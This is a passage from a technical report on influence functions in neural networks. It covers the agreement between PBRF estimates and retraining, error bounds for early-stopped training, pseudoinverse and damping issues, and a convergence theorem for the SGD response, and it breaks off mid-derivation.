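
For logistic regression, which was trained to convergence on a loss with a single minimum, all five differences vanish. For the neural networks, the three gaps are much larger than the two errors.

The Transformer is the clearest case of early stopping. It began to overfit after a few epochs, so Bae and colleagues trained it for only 10. Its non-convergence gap was the largest of the five gaps, but it exceeded the warm-start gap by only a small amount compared with the warm-start gap's reported uncertainty of about 5. The non-convergence gap was also the largest for VGG13 and ResNet-20 on MNIST, which were trained for 200 epochs.

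The non-convergence gap is the difference between a network that kept training on the real loss and one tied to the checkpoint's predictions. Most of this difference would probably appear even if nobody deleted an example, so the gap largely measures how unfinished training was. Consistent with this, the gap shrank in an MLP on MNIST as training time increased from 100 to 9,000 epochs.

The tiny linearization errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Deleting one example out of thousands barely moves the PBRF or its linearized version away from the checkpoint, so the two would stay close even if they moved in different directions. When Bae and colleagues deleted larger groups of examples, the linearization error rose sharply. Stronger damping lowered both the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

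Correlations are a better test, because they do not depend on the size of the effect. Bae and colleagues compared the changes in test loss that the influence function predicts with the changes under retraining and under the PBRF. These are the results on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from initialization (Pearson) | Retraining from checkpoint (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (Spearman) |
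|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so a few large values can dominate it. That may be why LeNet's Pearson correlation is 0.93 but its Spearman rank correlation is only 0.52. The retraining columns are also noisy. If each figure is computed from 20 deletions, unrelated quantities would produce a correlation beyond ±0.44 about 5% of the time. The difference between these columns and the PBRF column is still too large and too consistent to be chance.

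The choice of matrix mattered roughly as the derivation suggests. On four MLP tasks, the rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.91 to 0.94 with the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.71 to 0.88 with the ordinary Hessian.

### Is extra training to blame for the mismatch?

The data-fitting example shows why Bae and colleagues reject retraining from an unconverged checkpoint as a standard for judging the influence formula. Continuing training from θ = 3 without the value 10 moves θ to 2, a change of −1. Continuing with all the data moves it to 4, a change of +1. The effect of removing the value is therefore −2. The influence formula predicts −7/4, or −1.75, so comparing its prediction with −1 would overstate its error.

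They also tested a correction, which they call two-stage retraining. They continued training once with all the data and once without the example, then added the difference in parameters to the checkpoint. The Pearson correlations with influence estimates, computed here with the ordinary Hessian, were:

| MLP task | Retraining from checkpoint | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
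| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

This is good evidence that extra training hides much of the agreement. The correction removes nearly all of the difference from the PBRF on Energy, but a sizeable difference remains on the other three tasks.

In the data-fitting example, extra training adds exactly 1 to the result of every deletion, and adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. To lower the correlations in the table, extra training must therefore have affected the compared values unequally. Random batch order is one possible reason. The gradient of the test loss also changes as the network's parameters do, which could be another. Wei and colleagues found that averaging further-training runs over more random seeds always brought them closer to the estimates, which suggests that randomness is at least part of the reason.

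The further-training standard subtracts the effect of training longer and averages over 100 seeds. It uses the ordinary loss with no proximity term. Influence functions continued to agree with this standard as further training went on, but their scores never reached the best scores of a simple dot product between gradients. Subtracting the effect of extra training therefore makes the comparison fairer, but influence functions are still not especially accurate predictors.

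The argument is also no objection to retraining from the original initialization for the same number of steps, which measures the response. Bae and colleagues did not report that comparison. Their retraining from the original initialization ran for one and a half times as many epochs as the base network, so it also mixed the effect of removal with that of longer training. Wei and colleagues compared gradient-based estimates with retraining from scratch on Concrete and Energy and found almost no correlation, though noise between runs could account for some of that.

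### What agreement with the PBRF can establish

Later work has widely adopted the PBRF. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for graph neural networks, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) treats it as the quantity that group influence approximates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

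The main objection is that agreement with the PBRF is close to guaranteed. Wei and colleagues argue that the PBRF's objective is non-standard and tailored to be closer to influence functions. Since the damped Gauss–Newton estimate is the first-order approximation to the PBRF, a high correlation shows that the linearization and the solver are accurate, but it cannot show that the PBRF matches the effect of removing an example from any training run a developer would carry out.

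The PBRF is still useful for comparing algorithms. Grosse and colleagues used it to check a fast approximation of the inverse matrix and found that the approximation was about as accurate as LiSSA but took much less computation. They say they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand.

At θ = 3 in the data-fitting example, the undamped estimate and the derivative of the PBRF are both −7, while the converged influence is −6 and the response is −5.9. The gap between the estimate and the response is modest there, but it grows at earlier checkpoints. At the initialization, θ = 0, the estimate and the derivative of the PBRF are both −10, although the response is zero because no training has happened. More generally, an untrained network has a well-defined PBRF, and influence functions can approximate it well even though no example has yet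 affected the network.

Bae and colleagues tested their claim that finding mislabelled data does not require an exact match with retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of a subset of MNIST and ranked all the images by self-influence, the estimated effect on the model's loss of removing an example. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking uncovered more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions also worked well. This supports using the PBRF to find label errors, but the only baseline was checking images at random. Mislabelled images tend to have large losses and gradients, so ranking by loss alone might have found many of the same errors.

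## How the remaining path length bounds the error against the converged minimum

The checkpoint estimate and the converged influence come from the same formula evaluated at two points, so they should be close if the points are close and the formula varies slowly between them. In the data-fitting example, training stopped at θ = 3, a distance of 1 from the minimum, and the estimate also differed from the converged influence by 1. In a neural network, the same distance can cause a far larger error because the formula divides by curvatures that may be close to zero.

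### Changes in the gradient and in the Hessian

Write H_T and g_T for the Hessian and the example's gradient at the checkpoint, and H⋆ and g⋆ for the same quantities at the minimum. Adding and subtracting H_T⁻¹g⋆ splits the location gap into two terms:

H_T⁻¹g_T − H⋆⁻¹g⋆ = H_T⁻¹(g_T − g⋆) + (H_T⁻¹ − H⋆⁻¹)g⋆.

The first term comes from the change in the example's gradient and the second from the change in the inverse Hessian. The identity

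H_T⁻¹ − H⋆⁻¹ = H_T⁻¹(H⋆ − H_T)H⋆⁻¹

turns the second into a change in the Hessian itself, at the price of a second inverse.

Suppose that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least h > 0 at both points. Multiplying by an inverse Hessian then lengthens a vector at most 1/h times. Suppose also that, per unit of distance, the example's gradient changes by at most L_g and the curvature in any direction by at most L_H. The two terms then add up to

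‖H_T⁻¹g_T − H⋆⁻¹g⋆‖ ≤ (L_g/h + L_H‖g⋆‖/h²) × ‖θ_T − θ⋆‖.

The last factor is the drift, the distance from the checkpoint to the minimum.

This is a standard perturbation argument. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) proves the same bound for any quantity that solves an optimality condition. For an influence function, the condition is that the gradient is zero, and the quantity varies with the weight of an example. In the data-fitting example, h and L_g are 1 and L_H is 0, so the bound equals the drift, which is 1, and this is exactly the gap.

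In *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models*, Ghosh, Stephenson and colleagues (2020) derive a similar result for cross-validation, where influence functions predict the loss on left-out data. Their error also grows at most linearly with the drift. They treat the rate of change of the inverse Hessian as a separate constant and argue that its finiteness is a mild assumption because the inverse is bounded. That does not follow, since a bounded function can change arbitrarily fast. If the Hessian changes by at most L_H per unit of distance, their constant is at most L_H/h², which still contains the square of the curvature.

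### How small the drift has to be

When L_g, L_H and ‖g⋆‖ are 1, the drift is 0.01 and the smallest curvature h is 0.1, the error is at most 1.1, while the converged influence can be as large as 10. If h is 0.01 instead, the error bound is 101 and the influence is at most 100. The bound is then useless, because guessing zero for every example would be off by at most 100.

The bound breaks down because the curvature can change by 0.01 between the two points, which is as much as the smallest curvature itself. If a direction has curvature 0.02 at the checkpoint and 0.01 at the minimum, a gradient of 1 gives an estimate of 50 instead of 100. (For symmetric matrices a more careful argument replaces h² with h(h + L_H × drift), which lowers the bound from 101 to 51. That is still half of the largest possible influence.)

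Dividing the bound by the largest possible influence, ‖g⋆‖/h, gives a relative error of

(L_g/‖g⋆‖ + L_H/h) × drift.

The drift must therefore be small compared with h/L_H. Low-curvature directions need the most accurate convergence, even though they converge most slowly.

The bound also requires positive curvature at the checkpoint. In the one-parameter model with output θ² and target 1, the curvature at θ = 0.5 is negative, so there is no bound. The converged influence is 0. At θ = 0.6, where the curvature is 0.16, the estimate is −4.8 and the bound on the error is 10. At θ = 0.9, the estimate is −0.12 and the bound is 0.14.

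In high dimensions the bound can be much looser than this, because it assumes the worst direction everywhere. The exact gap is H_T⁻¹[(g_T − g⋆) + (H⋆ − H_T)r⋆], where r⋆ is the converged influence. A large change in the Hessian therefore adds little error if its product with r⋆ is small. When influence is measured on a test loss, errors along directions that barely affect that loss also matter little, but computing the test gradient at the checkpoint adds a further error.

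### Bounding the distance left to travel

Nobody who stops training early knows θ⋆, so the drift has to come from something measurable at the checkpoint. The usual route is through the path length. A straight line is the shortest way between two points, and gradient flow moves at speed ‖∇L‖, so

drift ≤ remaining path length = ∫ ‖∇L(θ(t))‖ dt, integrated from T to infinity.

If the remaining path length is finite, the parameters converge to a single point. If it is infinite, there may be no end point to compare the checkpoint with. The location gap depends only on the drift when training stops, whereas a comparison with the response involves the integrated drift.

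The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality gives a bound on the remaining path length. It holds if there is some μ > 0 such that

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

at every point on the path, where L* is the lowest value of the training loss. In words, the slope must be steep wherever the loss is well above its lowest value, so training cannot stall at a saddle point or a poor local minimum. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, trace the inequality to work by Polyak and Łojasiewicz in 1963. A strongly convex loss, one whose curvature is at least h everywhere, satisfies it with μ = h. Some non-convex losses satisfy it too, including some with whole valleys of minima.

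The proof tracks the square root of the excess loss, s(t) = √(L(θ(t)) − L*). Under gradient flow the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖², so

ds/dt = −‖∇L‖²/(2s).

The inequality gives ‖∇L‖ ≥ √(2μ) s. Substituting this for one of the two factors of ‖∇L‖ yields

ds/dt ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇L‖.

Now integrate from the checkpoint onwards. The right-hand side becomes −√(μ/2) times the remaining path length, and s cannot fall by more than its value at the checkpoint. Therefore

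remaining path length ≤ √(2(L(θ_T) − L*)/μ).

Applying the inequality again at the checkpoint bounds the excess loss by ‖∇L(θ_T)‖²/(2μ). The remaining path length is then at most ‖∇L(θ_T)‖/μ, which no longer depends on L*. For a strongly convex loss, this bound is the gradient norm divided by the smallest curvature.

In the quadratic model with curvatures 1 and 0.01, a run that starts at (1, 1) has a gradient norm of only 0.00905 at flow time 10, but it is still 0.905 from the minimum. Dividing the gradient norm by the smaller curvature, 0.01, gives this distance. A small gradient norm is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless you also know the smallest curvature.

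Combining this with the earlier bound, the error for a strongly convex loss is at most

(L_g/h² + L_H‖g⋆‖/h³) × ‖∇L(θ_T)‖.

Computing the gradient norm takes one pass over the training data. If the loss cannot be negative, the excess loss is also easy to bound, because it is at most L(θ_T). Finding a valid μ or h is harder, because it must hold along the part of the training path that has not been run.

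Koh and Liang's network had an excess loss of at least 0.02 at step 500,000. If the inequality held with μ = 0.01, the bound on the remaining path length would be at least 2, or 200 times the drift of 0.01 used above. The network may have been much closer to a minimum, but the bound does not rule out a distance of 2.

Replacing the drift by the path length also loosens the bound when the path is curved, because the path is then longer than the drift. Gupta and colleagues compare the two lengths using the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by μ. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the path of gradient flow is at most √κ times the distance to the nearest minimum. For a convex quadratic loss, this factor is at most 1 + 2.5√(log κ), and also at most the square root of the number of directions with nonzero curvature. When κ is one million, the √κ bound is 1,000 and the logarithmic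 bound is about 10.

Gupta and colleagues construct non-convex losses that satisfy the inequality but whose paths are longer than the straight-line distance by a factor that grows roughly like κ^(1/4), given enough dimensions. The flow on these losses finishes with one coordinate before it starts on the next, so it follows the edges of a cube instead of the diagonal. But near the end of training on a quadratic loss, usually only the error along the lowest-curvature direction is left, and the path is almost straight. The theorems cover gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps. Stochastic gradient descent can travel much further, because the noise in its steps lengthens the path without bringing it closer to the minimum.

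### Two tests of the bound

Blondel and colleagues tested their theorem on ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty), where the exact solution and its derivative have closed forms. They ran gradient descent for different numbers of iterations on a diabetes dataset and compared the error in the derivative with the error in the parameters. They differentiated with respect to the penalty strengths rather than the weights of examples, but the mathematics is the same. The measured error in the derivative closely followed the theoretical bound.

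They also differentiated through the iterations, which gave a much larger error at the same distance from the solution. This method computes the response, so in this report's terms the time gap was larger than the location gap. The same is true late in training in the data-fitting example. At flow time 10, the checkpoint estimate differs from the converged influence by 0.00018, and the response differs from it by 0.0015. The checkpoint estimate is then a better approximation to the converged influence than the response, even though the response is the exact derivative of the run.

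Ghosh and colleagues tried a model closer to deep learning, a recurrent network that labels names in text, such as those of organisations and places. They trained the full network, then retrained only the 99 parameters of its last layer. At several epochs they used influence functions to predict, for each of 500 sentences, the probability that the model would assign to the correct labels if that sentence were left out of training. The predictions were close to exact cross-validation even at early epochs, and the average error fell gradually as the fit improved.

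That fits a bound that is linear in the drift, but the test is fairly easy. Leaving out one of 14,987 sentences barely changes 99 parameters, so predicting no change at all might have come close too. The experiment also leaves out the main difficulty of large networks, their many directions of nearly zero curvature.

### Flat minima and the pseudoinverse

In a network with more parameters than it needs, the minima usually form a connected surface. *TLXML* (2025), a paper on influence functions for meta-learning, points out that the loss has zero curvature along this surface, and that the initialization and training algorithm determine where on the surface a run ends. The Hessian therefore has no inverse at such a minimum. *TLXML* replaces the inverse with the pseudoinverse H⁺, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the same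 replacement in their convergence theorem.

The pseudoinverse is not continuous. As an eigenvalue shrinks toward zero, its inverse grows without limit, but the pseudoinverse maps an eigenvalue of exactly zero to zero. *A Convergence Study for Reduced Rank Extrapolation on Nonlinear Systems* (2018) restates a theorem by Stewart that if a sequence of matrices converges, their pseudoinverses converge to the pseudoinverse of the limit if and only if the matrices eventually have the same rank as the limit. *On the perturbation of the Moore-Penrose inverse of a matrix* (2018) obtains the "only if" part from lower bounds on the distance between two pseudoinverses. A Hessian that has full rank at every checkpoint but loses rank at the minimum violates the rank condition.

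The problem can occur in a network with only two weights, a and b, whose output is ab. The network is trained with squared error on one input that appears twice, once with target 1 and once with target −1, and with a penalty of ½a². The training loss is then ½ + ½a²(1 + b²), so every point with a = 0 is a minimum. From a = 1 and b = 0, gradient flow shrinks a toward zero while b stays at 0, so the remaining path length is a. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds with μ = 1, and convergence is fast.

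At a checkpoint on this path, the curvature is 1 along a and a² along b. The gradient of the example with target −1 is 0 along a and equals a along b. The checkpoint estimate along b is therefore a/a² = 1/a, which grows as training shrinks a toward 0. At the minimum, the gradient and curvature along b are both zero, so the pseudoinverse gives a converged influence of 0.

| Remaining path length | Estimate without damping | Estimate with damping 0.01 |
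|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 0 (pseudoinverse if undamped) | 0 | 0 |

Without damping, the estimate gets worse as the run approaches its minimum, while the actual response along b levels off at about 0.86. The error bound allows the estimate to worsen because h = a² shrinks faster than the drift. Switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix would not help, since it equals the Hessian at every point on this path.

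One repair is to invert only the eigenvalues that will still be nonzero at the minimum. Here that means ignoring the direction b, which gives the correct value of 0 at every checkpoint. In a real network, one would have to distinguish curvatures approaching zero from those that are merely small. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that the nonzero eigenvalues at the minima stay above some fixed positive value, so the two groups would eventually separate. The two-weight network meets that assumption, but its undamped estimate still diverges because the assumption applies only to the minima, not to the checkpoints before them.

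### What damping repairs and what it costs

Damping removes the discontinuity because (H + λI)⁻¹ varies smoothly as an eigenvalue goes to zero. In the table, the damped estimate converges to 0, but it first rises to 5 and starts to fall only once the curvature a² drops below the damping of 0.01. More training can therefore make even a damped estimate worse for a while.

If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, damping raises the smallest curvature from h to h + λ. The error bound then holds with h + λ in place of h, provided that both the checkpoint estimate and the converged influence include the damping. The bound does not cover the difference between the damped and undamped converged influence. Damping shrinks the influence along a direction of curvature h by the fraction λ/(h + λ), and further training does not remove this bias.

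With the earlier constants, a drift of 0.01 and a smallest curvature of 0.01, the largest possible influence is 100 and the two errors trade off as follows:

| Damping λ | Bound on the error from stopping early | Largest bias from damping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 91 |

The sum is lowest at a damping of about 0.01, where it is still 75. Heavy damping makes the estimate almost independent of where training stopped, but it does so mainly by removing most of the influence along the low-curvature direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends the damped Gauss–Newton matrix because it stays invertible when a model has not fully converged, but the estimate can still be far from the converged influence.

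Whether the bias counts as an error depends on which quantity the estimate is meant to approximate. Damping near 1/T brings the estimate closer to the response of a run of length T, at least in the quadratic model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead defines influence through a probability distribution over parameters near the trained model, and shows that the damped formula is the leading term of that influence. The damping is how strongly the distribution concentrates around the trained parameters. A damped estimate is therefore aimed at the right quantity for someone who wants this local influence.

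### The error that remains at the minimum

Even at zero drift, the influence function estimates the effect of fully removing training data by extrapolating from a derivative. In the data-fitting example, it estimates a shift of −1.5 at the minimum, but the true shift is −2.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) analyses this truncation error for convex losses by comparing the influence function with a Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining examples instead of the full Hessian. For a quadratic loss, the Newton step is exact. In the data-fitting example, it divides −6 by 3 instead of 4 and gets −2. It takes much more computation at scale because each set of removed examples needs its own inverse Hessian.

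Their sharpest results are for logistic regression with n examples, p parameters and normally distributed features, where both p and the number of removed examples k are well below √n. Averaged over random sets of k examples, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distances in parameter space are:

- kp/n² between the Newton step and exact retraining
- (k^(3/2)p^(1/2) + k^(1/2)p^(3/2))/n² between the influence function and the Newton step

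In this setting, removing k random examples from a training set of n moves the model's p parameters by roughly √(kp)/n. Dividing each method's error by that distance gives a relative error of about (k + p)/n for the influence function and about √(kp)/n for the Newton step. With one example removed, 10 parameters and 10,000 training examples, the influence function's relative error is around 0.1%.

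For larger removed sets, part of the error is a common factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that adding up the Newton steps for the individual examples and multiplying by n/(n − k) is about as accurate as the full Newton step. If every removed set has the same size, an error in this factor does not affect rank-based tests such as the LDS.

Earlier bounds on the truncation error were much looser. They required a minimum curvature over the whole parameter domain and grew with the cube of its inverse, as the early-stopping bound does when it uses the gradient norm. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that, for logistic regression with the L2 penalty recommended in learning theory, such a bound grows with the number of examples even though the true error shrinks. They improve on it by requiring positive curvature only near the Newton step and by measuring how the Hessian changes along that step.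 A similar refinement could probably tighten the early-stopping bound, since the exact gap depends only on how the change in the Hessian acts on r⋆.

The guarantee is weaker for non-convex losses. The loss on the remaining examples has a local minimum near the Newton step, but retraining may end up somewhere else.

When a single example is removed, stopping early usually causes more error than truncation. The predicted effect of removal is the checkpoint estimate divided by N, so drift changes the prediction in proportion to drift/N. With a fixed number of parameters, the truncation error shrinks like 1/N². If the constants are near 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the truncation error is larger only when the drift is below about 0.0001.

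The two errors can also cancel. In the data-fitting example, the prediction of −1.75 from the checkpoint at θ = 3 is closer to the true shift than the prediction from the minimum.

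## A theorem that the response of a long run tends to the influence function

The remaining path length bounds the location gap, which is the difference between the checkpoint estimate and the converged influence. Analyzing the stopped run also requires a bound on the time gap, which is the difference between the converged influence and the response. A theorem that Mlodozeniec and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 gives conditions under which the time gap vanishes as training continues, except for a component that the training loss does not determine. It covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and does not require a convex loss.

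The theorem concerns infinitely long runs, so it does not quantify the error for a run that stopped at a particular step. However, one can turn its proof into an error bound for finite runs if the minimum has positive curvature in every direction.

### The statement

At step j, SGD uses the average loss over a random batch of B examples. Differentiating its update with respect to ε gives a recursion for the response:

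r_{j+1} = r_j − η_j H_j r_j + η_j (N/B) δ_j ∇ℓₖ(θ_j).

Here H_j is the average Hessian over the batch, and δ_j is 1 if the batch contains example k and 0 otherwise. A batch contains example k with probability B/N, so the average update is a step of length η_j along the response equation. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure ε as a fraction of the example's own weight, which makes their SGD response N times smaller. The differential equation in their proof leaves out this constant factor.)

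Write M for the set of stationary points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose that assumptions A1 to A6 below hold and that the parameters converge to M. Theorem 2 then states that, with probability one, the pair (θ_j, r_j) converges to the set

{ (θ⋆, H(θ⋆)⁺∇ℓₖ(θ⋆) + v) : θ⋆ ∈ M, H(θ⋆)v = 0 }.

The response of a long run approaches the influence function at a minimum of the loss, plus some vector v in the null space of the Hessian. The influence function uses the pseudoinverse H⁺ instead of the inverse Hessian, so the minimum can have flat directions.

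The theorem gives convergence to a set, which is weaker than convergence to a point. The parameters may keep moving slowly along a valley of minima, as long as the response stays close to the influence function at their current position. The theorem also doesn't cover runs that end at a saddle point, where Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge.

### Smoothness, step sizes and boundedness

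A1 requires the Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of example k to be bounded and Lipschitz continuous (they change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance). This rules out networks with ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero. The concrete-strength networks in the paper use GeLU, a smooth alternative. Taken literally, A1 also rules out fitting a number to data by squared error, because the gradient θ − 10 is unbounded, but the proof only needs A1 to hold in the region that the run visits.

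A2 requires the learning rates to satisfy

Σ η_j = ∞ and Σ η_j² < ∞.

The first sum is the total flow time. If it were finite, the parameters could stop moving before they reached a minimum. The second condition makes the noise from random batches die out. Learning rates proportional to j^(−a) satisfy both conditions if ½ < a ≤ 1.

Real schedules usually break one of the two conditions. A constant learning rate breaks the second, so the parameters keep jittering around the minimum. Dividing the learning rate by 10 at regular intervals breaks the first. Even if such a schedule continued forever, its total flow time would be only 1.11 times that of the first interval. Cosine schedules, which lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, usually end at or near zero after a fixed number of steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues themselves trained a vision transformer for 200,000 steps with a cosine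 schedule and a learning rate of 0.0001. If the schedule ended at zero, the learning rates sum to about 10. (The optimizer was AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, so this sum is not strictly a flow time.)

Schedules that satisfy A2 can be impractically slow. With η_j = 1/j, the flow time reaches 10 after about 12,000 steps and 20 after about 270 million. A2 also doesn't help in deciding when to stop, because any finite run could be the beginning of a schedule that satisfies it.

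A3 requires the parameters and the response to stay bounded throughout the SGD run, with probability one. This is the least satisfying of the six assumptions, because whether the response stays bounded is a large part of the question. Proofs that compare a random process with a differential equation often assume boundedness, but *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023) calls it a very strong assumption. In return, such proofs can handle equations with several solutions, as when a loss has many minima.

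A theorem by Borkar and Meyn proves boundedness instead of assuming it. *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods* (2022) describes it as the only result of this type to do so, and notes that it assumes a single solution. The theorem is unlikely to help here because, as stated in *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions* (2015), it requires the right-hand side of the differential equation to be Lipschitz continuous over the whole space. The response equation contains the product H(θ)r, which changes with θ at a rate proportional to r, so this rate is unbounded unless the Hessian is constant.

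### Conditions on the minima

A4 requires that, at every point in M, the gradient of example k has no component in the null space of the Hessian. Otherwise the example would keep moving the response along a direction with no curvature to restore it.

The condition holds automatically along directions that come from a symmetry of the model. In a network with output ab, for example, scaling a up and b down by the same factor changes no prediction, so every example's loss is constant along that curve and its gradient has no component along it. For generalized linear models such as logistic regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the response never has a component in the Hessian's null space during training. This holds because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, and the Hessian has curvature along every training input.

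A5 requires the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian to stay above a fixed positive value across all of M, so the curvature across a valley cannot approach zero as one moves along it. The network with output ab satisfies A5 if its single target is 1, because the nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b², which is at least 2 when ab = 1. With a target of 0, the minima are the two axes, and the eigenvalue at (a, 0) is a², which becomes arbitrarily small near the origin, so A5 fails.

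A6 has two parts. There must be a closed and bounded neighbourhood of M from which every gradient flow path converges to a point in M, at a uniform rate. The integrated drift of these paths must also have a common upper limit. Integrated drift is the integral of the distance to the end point over all flow time:

S = ∫ ‖θ(t) − θ⋆‖ dt, integrated from 0 to infinity.

A6 requires a bounded neighbourhood, so M must also be bounded. The minima of the ab network with target 1 form a curve that extends to infinity, so they violate A6 even though nearby paths converge quickly. A penalty on large parameters often removes this problem. One could probably also weaken A6 to cover only the minima near the run.

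### Integrated drift and path length

The second part of A6 bounds the integral over time of the distance to the limit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe it as a bound on the length of the trajectory, but length is the integral of speed. A path can have finite length even when the integral of its distance to the limit is infinite. This happens on the loss ¼θ⁴, where the distance to the minimum shrinks only like 1/√t.

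The drift at any time is at most the remaining path length. Integrating this over time and swapping the order of integration gives

S ≤ ∫ t ‖∇L(θ(t))‖ dt.

The path length is the same integral without the factor t, so integrated drift gives more weight to distance that the parameters cover late in training. If the parameters start at distance 1 from the minimum along a direction of curvature h, the path length is 1 for any h, but the integrated drift is 1/h, which is 100 when the curvature is 0.01.

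The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality is enough to make S finite. Under this inequality, the excess loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt), so the bound on the remaining path length from the previous section falls like e^(−μt). Integrating that bound gives

S ≤ √(2(L(θ(0)) − L*)/μ) / μ.

*Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) relates the inequality near a minimum to the Morse–Bott property, a geometric condition under which the minima form a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive in every direction perpendicular to it. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions* (2026) describes the two conditions as locally equivalent. At such a minimum, the Hessian's null space consists exactly of the directions tangent to the surface.

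A valley of this kind satisfies A5 and the integral condition in A6, at least locally. It may not satisfy A4, because the loss on example k may still be lower at one end of the valley floor than at the other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call A6 much less restrictive than strong convexity, which is fair, since a strongly convex loss has only one minimum and no flat directions.

### The proof for gradient flow

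Let g(t) be the gradient of example k at time t, and write H⋆ and g⋆ for the Hessian and this gradient at the end point θ⋆. The converged influence is r⋆ = H⋆⁺g⋆. The proof follows the error

x(t) = r(t) − r⋆.

Write E(t) = H(θ(t)) − H⋆ for the change in the Hessian between the current point and the end point. Substituting r = x + r⋆ into the response equation gives

dx/dt = −H⋆x − E(t)x + y(t), where y(t) = g(t) − g⋆ − E(t)r⋆.

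This step uses A4, which guarantees that H⋆r⋆ = g⋆. Without A4, y(t) would contain a constant term that never disappears.

If the parameters were already at θ⋆, both E and y would be zero. The error would then shrink along every direction of positive curvature and stay constant along every flat direction. During training, drift disturbs this simple system. With L_g and L_H as in the previous section and d(t) for the drift, the disturbances satisfy

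‖E(t)‖ ≤ L_H d(t) and ‖y(t)‖ ≤ K d(t), where K = L_g + L_H‖r⋆‖.

The next step is to show that the error stays bounded. The term −H⋆x can never increase the length of x, because H⋆ has no negative eigenvalues. Therefore

d‖x‖/dt ≤ L_H d(t)‖x‖ + K d(t).

Grönwall's inequality, a standard tool for bounding growth of this kind, then gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ e^(L_H S) (‖r⋆‖ + K S).

The starting error is ‖r⋆‖ because the response starts at zero. The right-hand side is finite because the integrated drift is finite, but it can still be very large. If L_H and ‖r⋆‖ are both 1, K is 2 and S is 10, the bound is about 460,000.

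Now call this bound C and split the error into a part along directions where H⋆ has positive curvature and a part in its null space. Let p(t) be the length of the curved part and h⋆ the smallest positive eigenvalue of H⋆. The curved part satisfies

dp/dt ≤ −h⋆p + (L_H C + K) d(t).

The first term pulls p toward zero and the drift pushes it away. Once the drift stays below some level, p decays until it is at most about that level divided by h⋆. The drift vanishes as training continues, so this bound shrinks to zero, and p does too. The response therefore converges to the influence function in these directions.

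The null-space part has no such pull. It starts at zero and moves by at most (L_H C + K)S in total, so it converges under gradient flow. Its limit depends on the whole path, and the curvature at the minimum gives no information about it. In the two-weight network from the previous section, for example, the response along b levels off at about 0.86 while the converged influence is 0, so the entire difference is a null-space component. Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that the null-space part may not converge at all under SGD.

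In several places the appendix gives the limiting influence as −H⁺∇ℓₖ, whereas the theorem has +H⁺∇ℓₖ. The positive sign is right, because with one parameter the solution of dr/dt = −hr + g tends to +g/h. The appendix defines the error correctly, and the slip does not affect the argument.

### From gradient flow to SGD

SGD follows the same equations with noise. The noise at each step has mean zero given the earlier steps, because the batch is a random sample, and the learning rates shrink under A2. A standard lemma from Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation then compares SGD with a gradient flow started from the SGD parameters and response at a given step. The largest difference between the two over a fixed stretch of flow time tends to zero as the starting step moves later in training.

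The fresh flow starts near the minima, so by A6 there is a single length of flow time after which its response is close to the set in the theorem, wherever near the minima it starts. SGD is still close to the flow at the end of that stretch, so it is close to the set too. Overlapping stretches cover the rest of training, and restarting the flow for each one prevents the errors from adding up, so SGD stays close to the set from then on.

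This argument needs the starting response of every new flow to be bounded, which is why the theorem assumes A3. The proof of boundedness for gradient flow does not carry over directly to SGD. Batch noise typically keeps SGD at a distance of around √η_j from a minimum, so its integrated drift is roughly the sum of η_j√η_j. With η_j = j^(−0.6), which satisfies A2, this is the sum of j^(−0.9), which is infinite. The response could still stay bounded because random errors may cancel, but proving this would take a different argument.

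### A bound for a finite run

Suppose the minimum is nondegenerate, meaning that every eigenvalue of H⋆ is at least h⋆ > 0. There is then no null-space part, and the whole error satisfies

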